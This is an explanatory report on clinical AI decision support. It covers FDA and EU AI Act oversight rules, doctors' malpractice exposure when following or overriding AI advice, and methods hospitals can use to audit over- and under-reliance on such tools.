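Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software failed the third criterion if it gave a specific output or supported time-critical decisions. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* explains that the agency thought both features might make clinicians more prone to automation bias. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, said the agency had added conditions that were arguably not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS)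 Software Guidance* (2026).

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comments. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January with a minor correction. The four criteria in the statute stayed the same.

The biggest change is that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An official confirmed at a March briefing that this can include a single risk score (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026, transcript). The software is still legally a device, so the agency could reverse this policy without a new law.

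The FDA now considers urgency only under the fourth criterion, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry has no time to review anything. For example, it does not intend to regulate software that helps clinicians plan for a lung transplant by estimating the risk of death 90 days and one year after the operation. It would regulate similar software that used near real-time measurements to guide immediate treatment. A sepsis alarm also remains a device. The FDA sets no fixed time limit, and the official at the briefing said some predictions about the next 24 hours may still pass.

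The official also said that software built on a language model can meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables review, but did not say whether a written rationale is enough. A rationale alone should not be enough, because it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

### Whether clinicians review what they can read

The fourth criterion concerns whether the software enables clinicians to review the basis for its recommendations, but they may not do so in practice. At the briefing, the FDA had no specific advice on what kind of user testing would show that review is possible. DocNotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026), a blog post, supports the principle but predicts that explanations will vary in quality and automation bias will persist. The experiments on explanations support these doubts, since clinicians often accepted more advice without getting better at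 spotting errors.

Some of the material the FDA wants developers to provide is also too long to read during an appointment. In another of its examples, software that ranks treatments for depression fails partly because it does not provide the full reports of the studies behind the ranking. A hospital committee can still read such reports before buying the software, and a doctor can look up the relevant one when she disagrees with a recommendation.

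That is a good reason to require developers to disclose the basis for recommendations, but a weaker reason to exempt their software from regulation. The exemption removes the regulator's check on the assumption that clinicians can check the recommendations themselves. A stricter rule could require developers to show that typical users reject a reasonable share of wrong recommendations.

The FDA's focus on urgency is also only partly convincing. The agency cites one 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference for its claim that automation bias increases in urgent situations. The claim is plausible, but the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment followed wrong mammogram grades when there was no emergency, so more time does not guarantee that clinicians will review the advice.

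### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

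Awareness of automation bias may not prevent it, since even the doctors in Pakistan who were trained in AI scored lower when the advice they received was flawed. Article 14 also doesn't require clinicians to have a good reason for disregarding an output, so it protects distancing as much as reasoned rejection.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and came into force on 27 July 2026. According to a European Parliament summary, the duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety laws from 2 August 2028. Medical devices are in the second group, which originally had a date of August 2027. A hospital that buys a tool now will probably still be using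 it in 2028, so it should ask the developer how the tool will meet Article 14.

### When a doctor may be liable

To win a malpractice case in either the United States or Germany, a patient generally has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). The table shows how these requirements apply to a doctor who receives an AI recommendation.

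| | The patient does well | The patient comes to harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor follows the advice** | Normally no claim, even if she never checked the advice | She may be liable if a reasonable doctor would not have given this treatment, whatever the software recommended |
| **The doctor rejects the advice** | Normally no claim, even if she had no good reason | She may be liable if a reasonable doctor would have given the recommended treatment, and she will have to explain why she did not |

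Doctors often face no liability for careless deference or distancing, because most of it does no harm. If a doctor makes a sensible decision to reject a recommendation and the patient is harmed, the doctor is not liable merely because the software turned out to be right.

The usual legal test is the standard of care, meaning what competent doctors do in such cases. In 2019, Price and colleagues analyzed eight scenarios involving medical AI and, according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, concluded that physicians would face liability only if they departed from this standard. HealthExec's *How to avoid malpractice suits stemming from AI utilization* adds that a doctor can depart from it by following unusual AI advice or by rejecting conventional advice. Price and colleagues found essentially no case law on medical AI, and in 2026 Tacconelli and colleagues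 still wrote that there were too few real negligence cases to study.

Under the Bolam test, English courts traditionally ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did. A doctor who distances herself from an AI score but gives ordinary care may pass this test. Her position is weaker if the score was right, because she can say little about why she ignored it.

### What mock jurors think of following AI

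Because there are so few real cases, researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. Their answers measure how people perceive a doctor's conduct, not what the law requires, and the participants did not hear opposing expert witnesses as a real jury would.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports the first such experiment, run in March 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor asked an AI system what dose of a chemotherapy drug to give. The system recommended either the standard dose (900 mg every three weeks) or an unusual one (4,500 mg), and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

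Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment a few years later and added two German groups, one of them physicians. German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, so physicians' opinions matter more there than jurors'. The table arranges the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave.

| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
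|---|---|---|---|---|
| **American public, 2020** | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| **American public, 2023** | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| **German public, 2023** | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| **German physicians, 2023–24** | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, regardless of the dose she gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points, regardless of what the AI recommended. Among Americans in 2023, the increases were 0.42 and 0.29 points. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the original finding held up. The ratings were in the same order, but the advantage of agreeing with the AI was about a third of its earlier size. A change in attitudes to AI may explain the drop, although the question's wording also differed slightly.

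A doctor who worries only about her rating should accept the AI's recommendation when it is standard care. When the AI recommends something unusual, she has to choose between the advantage of agreeing with it and the advantage of giving standard care. In 2020, accepting unusual advice still earned a higher rating than rejecting it (5.09 against 4.55). In the later experiment, the difference between accepting and rejecting it was not significant in any of the three groups.

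In a study by Bernstein and colleagues, AI made more difference to how people judged radiologists. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In one case, the abnormality was a bleed in the brain:

| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
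|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Bernstein attributes the harsher judgments partly to a belief that AI gets everything right. That belief may have contributed, but the AI's finding is also some evidence that the bleed was visible on the scan, so participants had a legitimate reason to think a careful radiologist should have seen it. The one-third figure shows that information about errors can help a radiologist who agreed with the AI, but it does not by itself show how much it would help one who disagreed.

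In a later experiment with 282 participants, the team varied how many times the radiologist reviewed a brain scan. The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist wrongly reported no bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants thought the radiologist was at fault after one review, compared with 53% after two. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on this 22-point gap is about 11 points. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also help when the AI misses the abnormality. A department would have to weigh this possible legal benefit, and any benefit to patients, against the extra reading time.

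### Following advice to avoid blame

If disagreeing with software would look bad in court, a doctor may follow its advice even when she believes it is worse for the patient. This defensive deference differs from automation bias because she has examined the advice and does not trust it.

As Tobia and colleagues point out, a doctor's legal risk depends on the chance of harm as well as on how people would judge her afterwards. Suppose a doctor thinks that her preferred treatment would harm 5 in 100 patients like this one, and that the software's choice would harm 6. If a patient came to harm, jurors would blame her 75% of the time if she had rejected the software's advice and 50% of the time if she had followed it. For every 100 patients, she could then expect blame in 3.75 cases if she used her own treatment, but in only 3 if she followed the software. Following the software would therefore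 reduce her risk of blame but harm one more patient in every 100. She would no longer have this incentive if the software's choice harmed more than 7.5 patients in 100.

There is little evidence of how often doctors do this. In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), British clinicians held simulated consultations with actors and a mock AI tool. One felt "slightly under pressure" to start a patient on insulin and would have been more comfortable continuing with lifestyle changes. This shows that a tool can push a doctor away from her own preference, but the clinician did not attribute the pressure to fear of a lawsuit.

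Physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that they or their colleagues might default to an AI system's decision in a busy hospital. They still considered their own clinical judgement the best protection for patients and themselves.

Legal worries could also keep doctors from consulting the software when they need it most. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes a mathematical model by Dai and colleagues in which physicians overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them and avoid it in uncertain cases, where they might have to reject its advice and defend that choice later. Natale, in *Defensive medicine in the era of artificial intelligence*, warns that doctors may also order unnecessary tests to protect themselves.

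### Clinicians as liability sinks

Lawton and colleagues argue that clinicians are at risk of becoming "liability sinks", who absorb blame for faults that developers and hospitals caused. The clinician makes the final decision, so she is likely to be liable for it even though she has no control over how the software reached its output. British product liability law dates from the 1980s and is hard to apply to AI, so she or the patient would struggle to hold the developer responsible. The EU has since reformed its product liability rules, but the reform does not cover the UK.

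The clinicians in the study mostly assumed they would be liable. When the researchers asked who would be liable if something went wrong, several answered "Me". Another would not put her registration with the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, "on the line" for the tool's statistics.

The metaphor can exaggerate how much falls on the individual clinician, because a hospital or insurer often pays the damages. But the clinician still faces any disciplinary hearing and any distress at having harmed a patient.

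Lawton and colleagues recommend that hospitals should use only tools that give clinicians information, such as risk figures, not treatment recommendations, until product liability law changes. Most of the clinicians preferred this kind of tool. It would probably reduce the pressure to follow a specific instruction, but a risk figure can still conflict with a doctor's judgement. One clinician, using the version that made no recommendations, found it "unpleasant" to disagree with the tool. A patient's lawyer could ask why a doctor ignored a high risk score, just as they could ask why she rejected a recommended treatment.

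### What developers and hospitals should do

A more direct remedy is to give duties to the organisations that can prevent the errors. A doctor can reject a wrong recommendation, but only the developer can correct the model for everyone who uses it. Lawton and colleagues propose that developers, and the hospitals that introduce the tools, should share liability with clinicians.

They also want developers to train clinicians and tell them what the tool is for, where it has been tested, what its training data lack and how its thresholds work. This overlaps with what the FDA recommends for reviewable software. The information would help doctors decide when to trust a tool, but developers could also use it to protect themselves. If a manual lists twenty situations in which the output may be wrong, the developer can blame any doctor who overlooked one. Hospitals should therefore ask developers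 to show the most important limits on the screen when they apply to the patient.

Hospitals also have duties. Lawton and colleagues ask them to explain how clinicians should handle disagreements with each tool and to give staff protected time to learn about it. Hospital policy should make clear that doctors do not have to defer to the software and that overriding it is not in itself a mistake. Bernstein's results suggest that hospitals should also keep records of the tool's error rates, because these could help a doctor defend a reasonable decision. Price and colleagues advise checking how malpractice insurers cover the use of AI.

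### How to record an override or an acceptance

A useful note records what the software recommended, what the doctor checked, why she made her decision and what would change it. She needs to give a reason for accepting a recommendation as much as for overriding one, because otherwise nobody can tell later whether she reviewed the advice or deferred to it. None of the mock-jury experiments tested whether such notes reduce liability. The doctor should write the note when she makes the decision and include only checks she made, since computer logs may show which results she opened.

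The first example is an override for the stable transplant patient with a red score:

> The rejection score is red today. I am not ordering a biopsy because creatinine has been stable for a year, the patient reports no missed doses, and the extra blood tests were for a travel certificate. I have sent urine protein and donor antibody tests and will see the patient in two weeks. I would order a biopsy if creatinine clearly rose or the tests showed new antibodies.

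The second is an acceptance for the patient who had started clarithromycin:

> The language model recommended measuring the tacrolimus level today, and I agree. Creatinine has risen since the patient started clarithromycin last week. I confirmed the prescription and looked up its interaction with tacrolimus. If the level is normal, I will reconsider rejection and discuss a biopsy.

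## Measuring deference and distancing in use

Notes like these show how one doctor reached one decision. To find out whether a department tends to defer or to distance itself, a hospital has to compare many decisions with the patients' later outcomes. The override rate, the share of recommendations that clinicians decline, is the easiest figure to get because the software usually logs it.

### Why an override rate says little

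*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, or 60%. In 650 of these overrides, they selected the reason that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are steps in a critical review, so most of the overrides may have been postponed decisions rather than rejections. However, a doctor in a hurry may click any reason that closes the window, so the hospital would have to check for a second blood pressure reading to know whether she repeated the measurement.

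Some overrides result only from a fault in the software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check patients' home medicines on hospital admission that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Very high override rates still deserve attention. They can exceed 90% for medication alerts, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit that makes clinicians miss correct alerts too.

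A low override rate isn't reassuring either, because a department that accepted every recommendation without looking would have a rate of zero. Agreement between clinicians and software has the same weakness, because a doctor and a tool that reach the same diagnosis separately will agree even though the tool has changed nothing. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, analysed about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians and found agreement of up to 81%, but the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied widely.

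### Two measures for disagreements

The informative cases are those in which the clinician and the tool first disagree and one of them is right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures for them:

- **Correct advice accepted:** of the cases where the clinician was wrong at first and the tool was right, the share in which she changed to the right answer.
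- **Correct judgement kept:** of the cases where the clinician was right at first and the tool was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

A low value on the first measure means under-reliance, and a low value on the second means over-reliance. For a yes-or-no question, every disagreement counts toward one of the two measures. When there are more than two possible answers, the clinician and the AI can both be wrong in different ways, and the hospital should count those cases separately.

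*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately, ten of which used this approach. Nearly all the experiments tested lay people, but *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) applied the two measures to 223 dermatologists. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", then saw an AI rating and could change their own. The researchers had told them that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on five of the 24 images.

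The dermatologists accepted correct advice in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%) and kept a correct judgement in 487 of 569 (86%). Their accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 65%, although copying the AI would have given them 79%.

These figures also imply that doctors gave in to wrong advice slightly more often (14%) than they accepted correct advice (10%). The scoring may partly explain the difference, because Küper and colleagues counted any answer near the middle of the scale as wrong. Moving from a right answer to the middle therefore counted as giving in to wrong advice, but moving from a wrong answer to the middle did not count as accepting correct advice. A hospital that asks doctors for probabilities should record how far each estimate moved as well as whether it crossed a cutoff.

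Dermatologists with more trust in the system accepted more of its correct advice but kept fewer of their own correct judgements. A campaign to raise trust could therefore improve the first measure while worsening the second, and a survey of trust can't replace either.

In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini also found more under-reliance than over-reliance. They combined simulations from six diagnostic settings, involving more than 300 clinicians, who accepted the AI's answer in 28% of disagreements. The share ranged from 13% for knee scans to 44% for spinal X-rays, so a hospital can't assume that its clinicians also tend to rely on AI too little.

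Cabitza and colleagues propose a single score for appropriate reliance and call anything below 20% insufficient, but the two separate measures are safer. The score divides by all cases, yet when the doctor and the AI were both right from the start, it counts the case as a success only if the doctor's confidence rises. Suppose a doctor is right, fully certain and in agreement with the tool in 90 of 100 cases, and settles the ten disagreements correctly. She decides every case correctly but scores 10%, because her confidence cannot rise in the other 90.

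### What to record

The audit needs five pieces of information about each case.

| What to record | When | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| **First judgement** | Before the output appears | Accepting advice looks the same as having agreed all along |
| **Recommendation** | When it appears, with the software version | An update can look like a change in the clinicians |
| **Final decision** | At the end of the visit, including steps such as an earlier appointment | Partial acceptance looks like rejection |
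| **Later outcome** | After the period that the tool predicts | Nobody knows who was right |
| **Whether the clinician understood the rationale** | After the output appears but before the final decision | Distancing looks like any other rejection |

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends recording the first three and examining changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. The last item is the hardest to collect. A clinician who has already rejected a recommendation may justify herself by saying she didn't understand it, so the question should come before she decides. It is better to ask "What about this patient led to this output?" than "Did you understand it?", because a reviewer can compare her answer with what was on the screen. Asking will also make some clinicians think harder than usual, so the audit may find less distancing than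 occurs on an ordinary day.

Writing down a first judgement takes time, so a hospital could ask for one only in certain weeks. Managers should promise not to use these judgements in disciplinary cases. A doctor who fears that her first judgement will count against her may look at the AI's score before entering it, and the data would then not show her disagreement with the score.

### An audit of 100 disagreements

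Two hypothetical units use the same transplant tool. In each unit, the hospital collects 100 cases in which the tool and the clinician disagree about whether a patient is rejecting the kidney, and later finds that the tool was right in 60 and the clinician in 40.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct advice accepted (of 60)** | 24 (40%) | 54 (90%) |
| **Correct judgements kept (of 40)** | 34 (85%) | 16 (40%) |
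| **Right final decisions (of 100)** | 58 | 70 |
| **Override rate in these cases** | 70% | 22% |

The clinicians would have been right in 60 cases if they had followed every recommendation and in 40 if they had ignored every one. Unit A therefore did slightly worse than it would have by always following the tool. Unit B did better than it would have with either rule, even though its clinicians gave up most of their correct judgements.

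Unit B's clinicians are only slightly better than unit A's at telling good advice from bad. They accepted 90% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice, a gap of 30 points, while unit A's clinicians accepted 40% and 15%, a gap of 25 points. Unit B benefits mainly because its clinicians follow the tool more often and the tool is usually right. If the tool were right in only 40 of the 100 disagreements and the clinicians behaved the same way, unit A would reach 67 right decisions and unit B 60. *MDEF-AI* makes the general point that systems with the same technical performance can lead to different clinical results, depending on how clinicians use them.

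The totals also weight all errors equally. Unit B's clinicians abandoned a correct judgement in 24 cases, compared with six in unit A. If abandoning a correct judgement does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, unit A's errors do less harm overall.

With 100 cases in each unit, the 12-point difference in right decisions has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it could be due to chance. The 50-point difference in accepted advice is too large to be due to chance. An audit of this size can therefore show how a unit responds to advice, but showing which unit makes better decisions would take more cases.

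Unit A's low acceptance could come from distancing or from a general reluctance to use the tool. To tell them apart, the hospital splits the 60 cases in which the tool was right:

| | Correct advice accepted |
|---|---|
| **Clinician understood the rationale** | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| **Clinician did not understand it** | 8 of 40 (20%) |

Distancing would produce this pattern. If the clinicians simply disliked the tool, they should have accepted about 40% in both rows.

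The hospital should split the other 40 cases the same way. Suppose the clinicians gave up a correct judgement in five of the 15 cases where they understood the rationale and in one of the 25 where they did not. Understanding the rationale would then have made them more willing to accept wrong advice as well, and a clearer explanation might cause new errors.

### Difficult cases and missing outcomes

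Understanding may not be the reason for the difference in unit A. Some disagreements are easy to settle because a second look at the record shows that the tool is right, and the rationale in those cases is probably easier to understand too. The next table divides the same 60 cases by whether a second look would have settled them.

| | Understood | Not understood |
|---|---|---|
| **A second look settles it** | 16 of 18 accepted | 8 of 9 accepted |
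| **A second look does not settle it** | 0 of 2 accepted | 0 of 31 accepted |

Here, the clinicians accepted the tool's recommendation in eight of every nine easy cases and in none of the hard ones, whether or not they understood the rationale. The totals are still 16 of 20 and 8 of 40, even though understanding made no difference. To check whether case difficulty explains such a gap, two colleagues who have not seen the tool's output can rate how hard each case is, and the hospital can then compare acceptance rates among cases of similar difficulty.

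Raees and Papangelis note that researchers often don't account for case difficulty. Its effect is hard to predict. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the more able participants did better on both measures in complex cases than in simple ones. Showing the explanation for a randomly chosen half of the patients would be a stronger test, because hard cases would then tend to be spread evenly between the halves.

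Missing outcomes can be even more misleading. A doctor who accepts a warning orders a biopsy and learns whether the kidney is being rejected, but one who dismisses it orders none and may never discover a mild rejection. Suppose that all 100 of unit A's disagreements began with a warning that the clinician did not share, and that 12 of the 36 rejections she wrongly dismissed are never discovered. The hospital will count those 12 dismissals as cases in which she was right to keep her own judgement. Unit A will then appear to have made 70 right decisions, the same number as unit B, when it actually made 58.

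Successful treatment can cause the opposite error. If the doctor acts on a warning and prevents the rejection, the warning looks false afterwards.

A hospital can reduce these problems by following all patients for the same length of time and by giving a random sample of those with dismissed warnings the same blood and urine tests as the others. Specialists who don't know the tool's output or the clinician's judgment can assess the unclear cases. If some cases remain unclear, the hospital can calculate both measures twice, first assuming that the tool was right in all of those cases and then assuming that the clinician was. If the two calculations lead to different conclusions, the audit is inconclusive.

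### The Berlin trial and low use

All of this assumes that clinicians looked at the recommendation. The Charité's randomised trial, PRIMA-AI, shows why a hospital has to check this. Osmanodja and colleagues enrolled 76 kidney transplant patients whose kidney function was less than about a third of normal. Doctors treating 36 of them, chosen at random, could open a score for the patient's risk of losing the transplant within a year. The other 40 patients received usual care. The researchers hoped that a high score would prompt doctors to discuss what would follow if the kidney failed, such as dialysis or another transplant.

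In *Investigating the Impact of AI on Shared Decision-Making in Post-Kidney Transplant Care* (Osmanodja, Sassi and colleagues, 2024), doctors learned in advance how the developers had built and tested the model. Doctors who agreed with a high score were to discuss the risk with the patient when there was time, while those who disagreed were to reconsider the risk factors and could then ignore the score.

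Over 12 months, 14 of the 36 patients in the AI group (39%) recalled such a conversation, compared with 16 of the 40 in the other group (40%). The groups did not differ measurably in how patients took part in decisions, how distressed they were or how they rated their relationship with their doctor. Three patients in the AI group and seven in the other group lost the transplant, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and Osmanodja and colleagues consider a real effect implausible.

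The trial does not rule out a benefit. The researchers had planned for 122 patients and expected conversations with only 10 to 15% of those in usual care. The actual figure was 40%, which left the tool less room to help. Doctors may already discuss the future with patients whose kidneys work this badly. The result is compatible with the tool cutting the odds of a conversation by about two-thirds, raising them to more than two and a half times as high, or anything in between.

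The doctors also hardly used the score. In the survey after the trial, one reported using it at every visit and the others at 0 to 30% of visits. Besides the lack of time and of any immediate consequence for treatment, they said they saw no need for it, it was in a separate tab, and no alert drew attention to high scores. The tab was probably a minor obstacle, since it opened with one click and doctors reached laboratory results the same way. The researchers had decided against alerts because several doctors thought the score was irrelevant to their daily work.

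None of these main barriers was difficulty understanding the score, so the low use is not evidence of distancing. The survey doesn't completely rule out distancing, because a doctor who stopped using the score after failing to understand it might also report that she saw no need for it. The doctors estimated their own use, and the trial did not collect their first judgements, so nobody can calculate the two reliance measures from its data.

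*How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support*, a systematic review, found that researchers rarely report how much clinicians use such systems, and that use appears to be low where they do. Hospitals can avoid confusing low use with rejection by counting each stage separately, as *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* does for an alert about opioid overdose. It measures whether the alert reached clinicians separately from whether they ordered the antidote, and also counts orders that they selected but never signed.

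Suppose a transplant clinic's tool produces 200 red scores and the doctors open 40. In 25 of those 40 cases, they already thought the risk was high. They reject nine of the other 15 scores, and in six of those nine cases they cannot say what led to the score. Counting every unopened or rejected score as an override would give 169 overrides, of which at most six were distancing. Better explanations could help with those six, but not with the 160 scores that nobody opened.

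A cancer trial by Manz and colleagues, which Osmanodja and colleagues discuss, suggests what might help when clinicians make little use of AI predictions. It combined predictions of death with weekly lists of high-risk patients, emails comparing clinicians with their peers, and text messages before appointments. Clinicians had more conversations about serious illness. The trial tested these measures together, so it does not show which of them made the difference.

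### Doctors who did not learn from outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors who use an AI tool for long enough adjust their trust in it as they see how their patients fare. If they do, hospitals might be able to do without audits. In two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

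The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug as the correct answer.

| | Label: highly sensitive | Label: less sensitive | Correct rating |
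|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug works: patients treated** | 89% | 56% | |
| **Drug works: average rating** | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| **Useless drug: patients treated** | 78% | 37% | |
| **Useless drug: average rating** | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' own choices helped hide the error. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, so they saw what happened without the drug in only about three. They treated about 17 of the 30 others. Because the drug worked and more of the first group received it, about 19 patients in that group recovered, compared with about 14 in the second, which made the labels look correct. A physician could have noticed the error only by comparing treated with untreated patients under each label.

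The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients are close to 70 in both experiments, which is also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have reported that percentage without subtracting the patients who would have recovered anyway. This could explain why they thought a useless drug worked, but not why they rated it 20 points higher under one label than under the other.

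The experiments were artificial. The physicians had no history, examination or test results to check the labels against, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, so following it at first was reasonable. But they had unusually good conditions for learning, with 60 patients in a row and an immediate result for each. The experiments also had no group that received the same labels from a colleague or a guideline. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in lay people, without describing the labels as AI-generated, so the problem may be trust in labels generally.

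A transplant doctor has much worse conditions for learning how far to trust the scores. She waits up to 90 days for each outcome, sees few rejections and treats other patients in between. If she ignores red scores, she orders few biopsies and seldom discovers that a score was right. If she acts on all of them, she never sees what would have happened if she hadn't. Experience alone is therefore a poor way to correct too much or too little trust.

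The hospital can give doctors the comparison they can't make individually. It could send each unit a short report on past disagreements between doctors and the tool, showing how often the tool was right when doctors followed it and when they did not, with a few cases of each kind to discuss. Vinas and colleagues did not test whether such a report would have changed the physicians' minds.

### A monitoring schedule

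The intervals below are a reasonable starting point, but nobody has tested them.

| When | What to check |
|---|---|
| **Before launch** | Run the tool in the background while clinicians record their own judgements. Count the disagreements and who was right. Set a limit on alerts per clinician per shift. |
| **Weekly for the first two months** | How many outputs clinicians open, how many alerts they receive and whether any appear at the wrong moment |
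| **After 100 disagreements with known outcomes** | Both reliance measures, split by understanding and by difficulty |
| **Every three months** | Reasons for overrides, and how many alerts lead to any action. Discuss ten rejected recommendations with the clinicians who rejected them. |
| **Every year, and after any change to the software, threshold or display** | The full audit again, with a random sample of cases in which clinician and tool agreed |

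The first full audit of a score that predicts rejection within 90 days can't be finished until 90 days after the last case. A small clinic may need years to collect 100 disagreements. It could instead have its doctors judge past patients with known outcomes, as in the test of explanations before purchase, although doctors may behave differently when no patient is waiting.

Between audits, a hospital can watch for sudden changes without knowing any outcomes. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study in radiology, tracked how often readers agreed with the AI. It also used a method called CUSUM to keep a running total of how far the AI's outputs departed from their usual level. Small random departures cancel out, but a lasting shift adds up until the total crosses a limit and triggers a check. The signal can't show whether the clinicians or the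 software got worse, so someone has to look at the cases.

*A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends splitting override rates by specialty, ward, seniority and profession. If senior specialists override most alerts and junior doctors accept most of them, the average may look moderate even though both groups have a problem. These small groups will often differ by chance, so a difference should prompt a conversation before any compulsory training.

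### What each pattern calls for

| Pattern | Likely problem | First response |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinicians seldom open the output** | Non-use | Agree on what a high score should lead to and show it where clinicians write their notes. Withdraw the tool if no decision depends on it. |
| **They reject correct advice mainly when they don't understand it** | Distancing | Show dated values that they can check, and teach them what to do when a disagreement remains unexplained. |
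| **They reject correct advice whether or not they understand it** | Distrust, unfamiliarity or too many false alarms | Show the tool's local record, let clinicians practise with feedback, and review the threshold. |
| **They accept most correct advice but give up many correct judgements** | Deference | Ask for their own assessment first and teach the tool's common errors using real cases. |
| **They reject most correct advice and give up many correct judgements** | They can't tell good advice from bad, or the display misleads them | Suspend the tool for these decisions until the hospital finds the cause. |
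| **They accept most correct advice and keep most correct judgements** | None visible in the disagreements | Continue, and keep checking a sample of agreements. |

The hospital should calculate both measures again after any change, because a remedy for distancing can produce deference. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, people accepted more correct advice when explanations used examples than when they listed features, but people who saw examples also kept fewer of their own correct judgements than people who saw no explanation. Explanations may also not help people catch wrong advice, as in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues.

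Suppose unit A gets a new explanation, and the share of correct advice its clinicians accept rises from 40% to 60%. If the share of their own correct judgements that they keep also falls from 85% to 50%, they will be right in 56 of 100 disagreements, down from 58. The hospital should then withdraw the explanation, even if the clinicians like it and the override rate has fallen.
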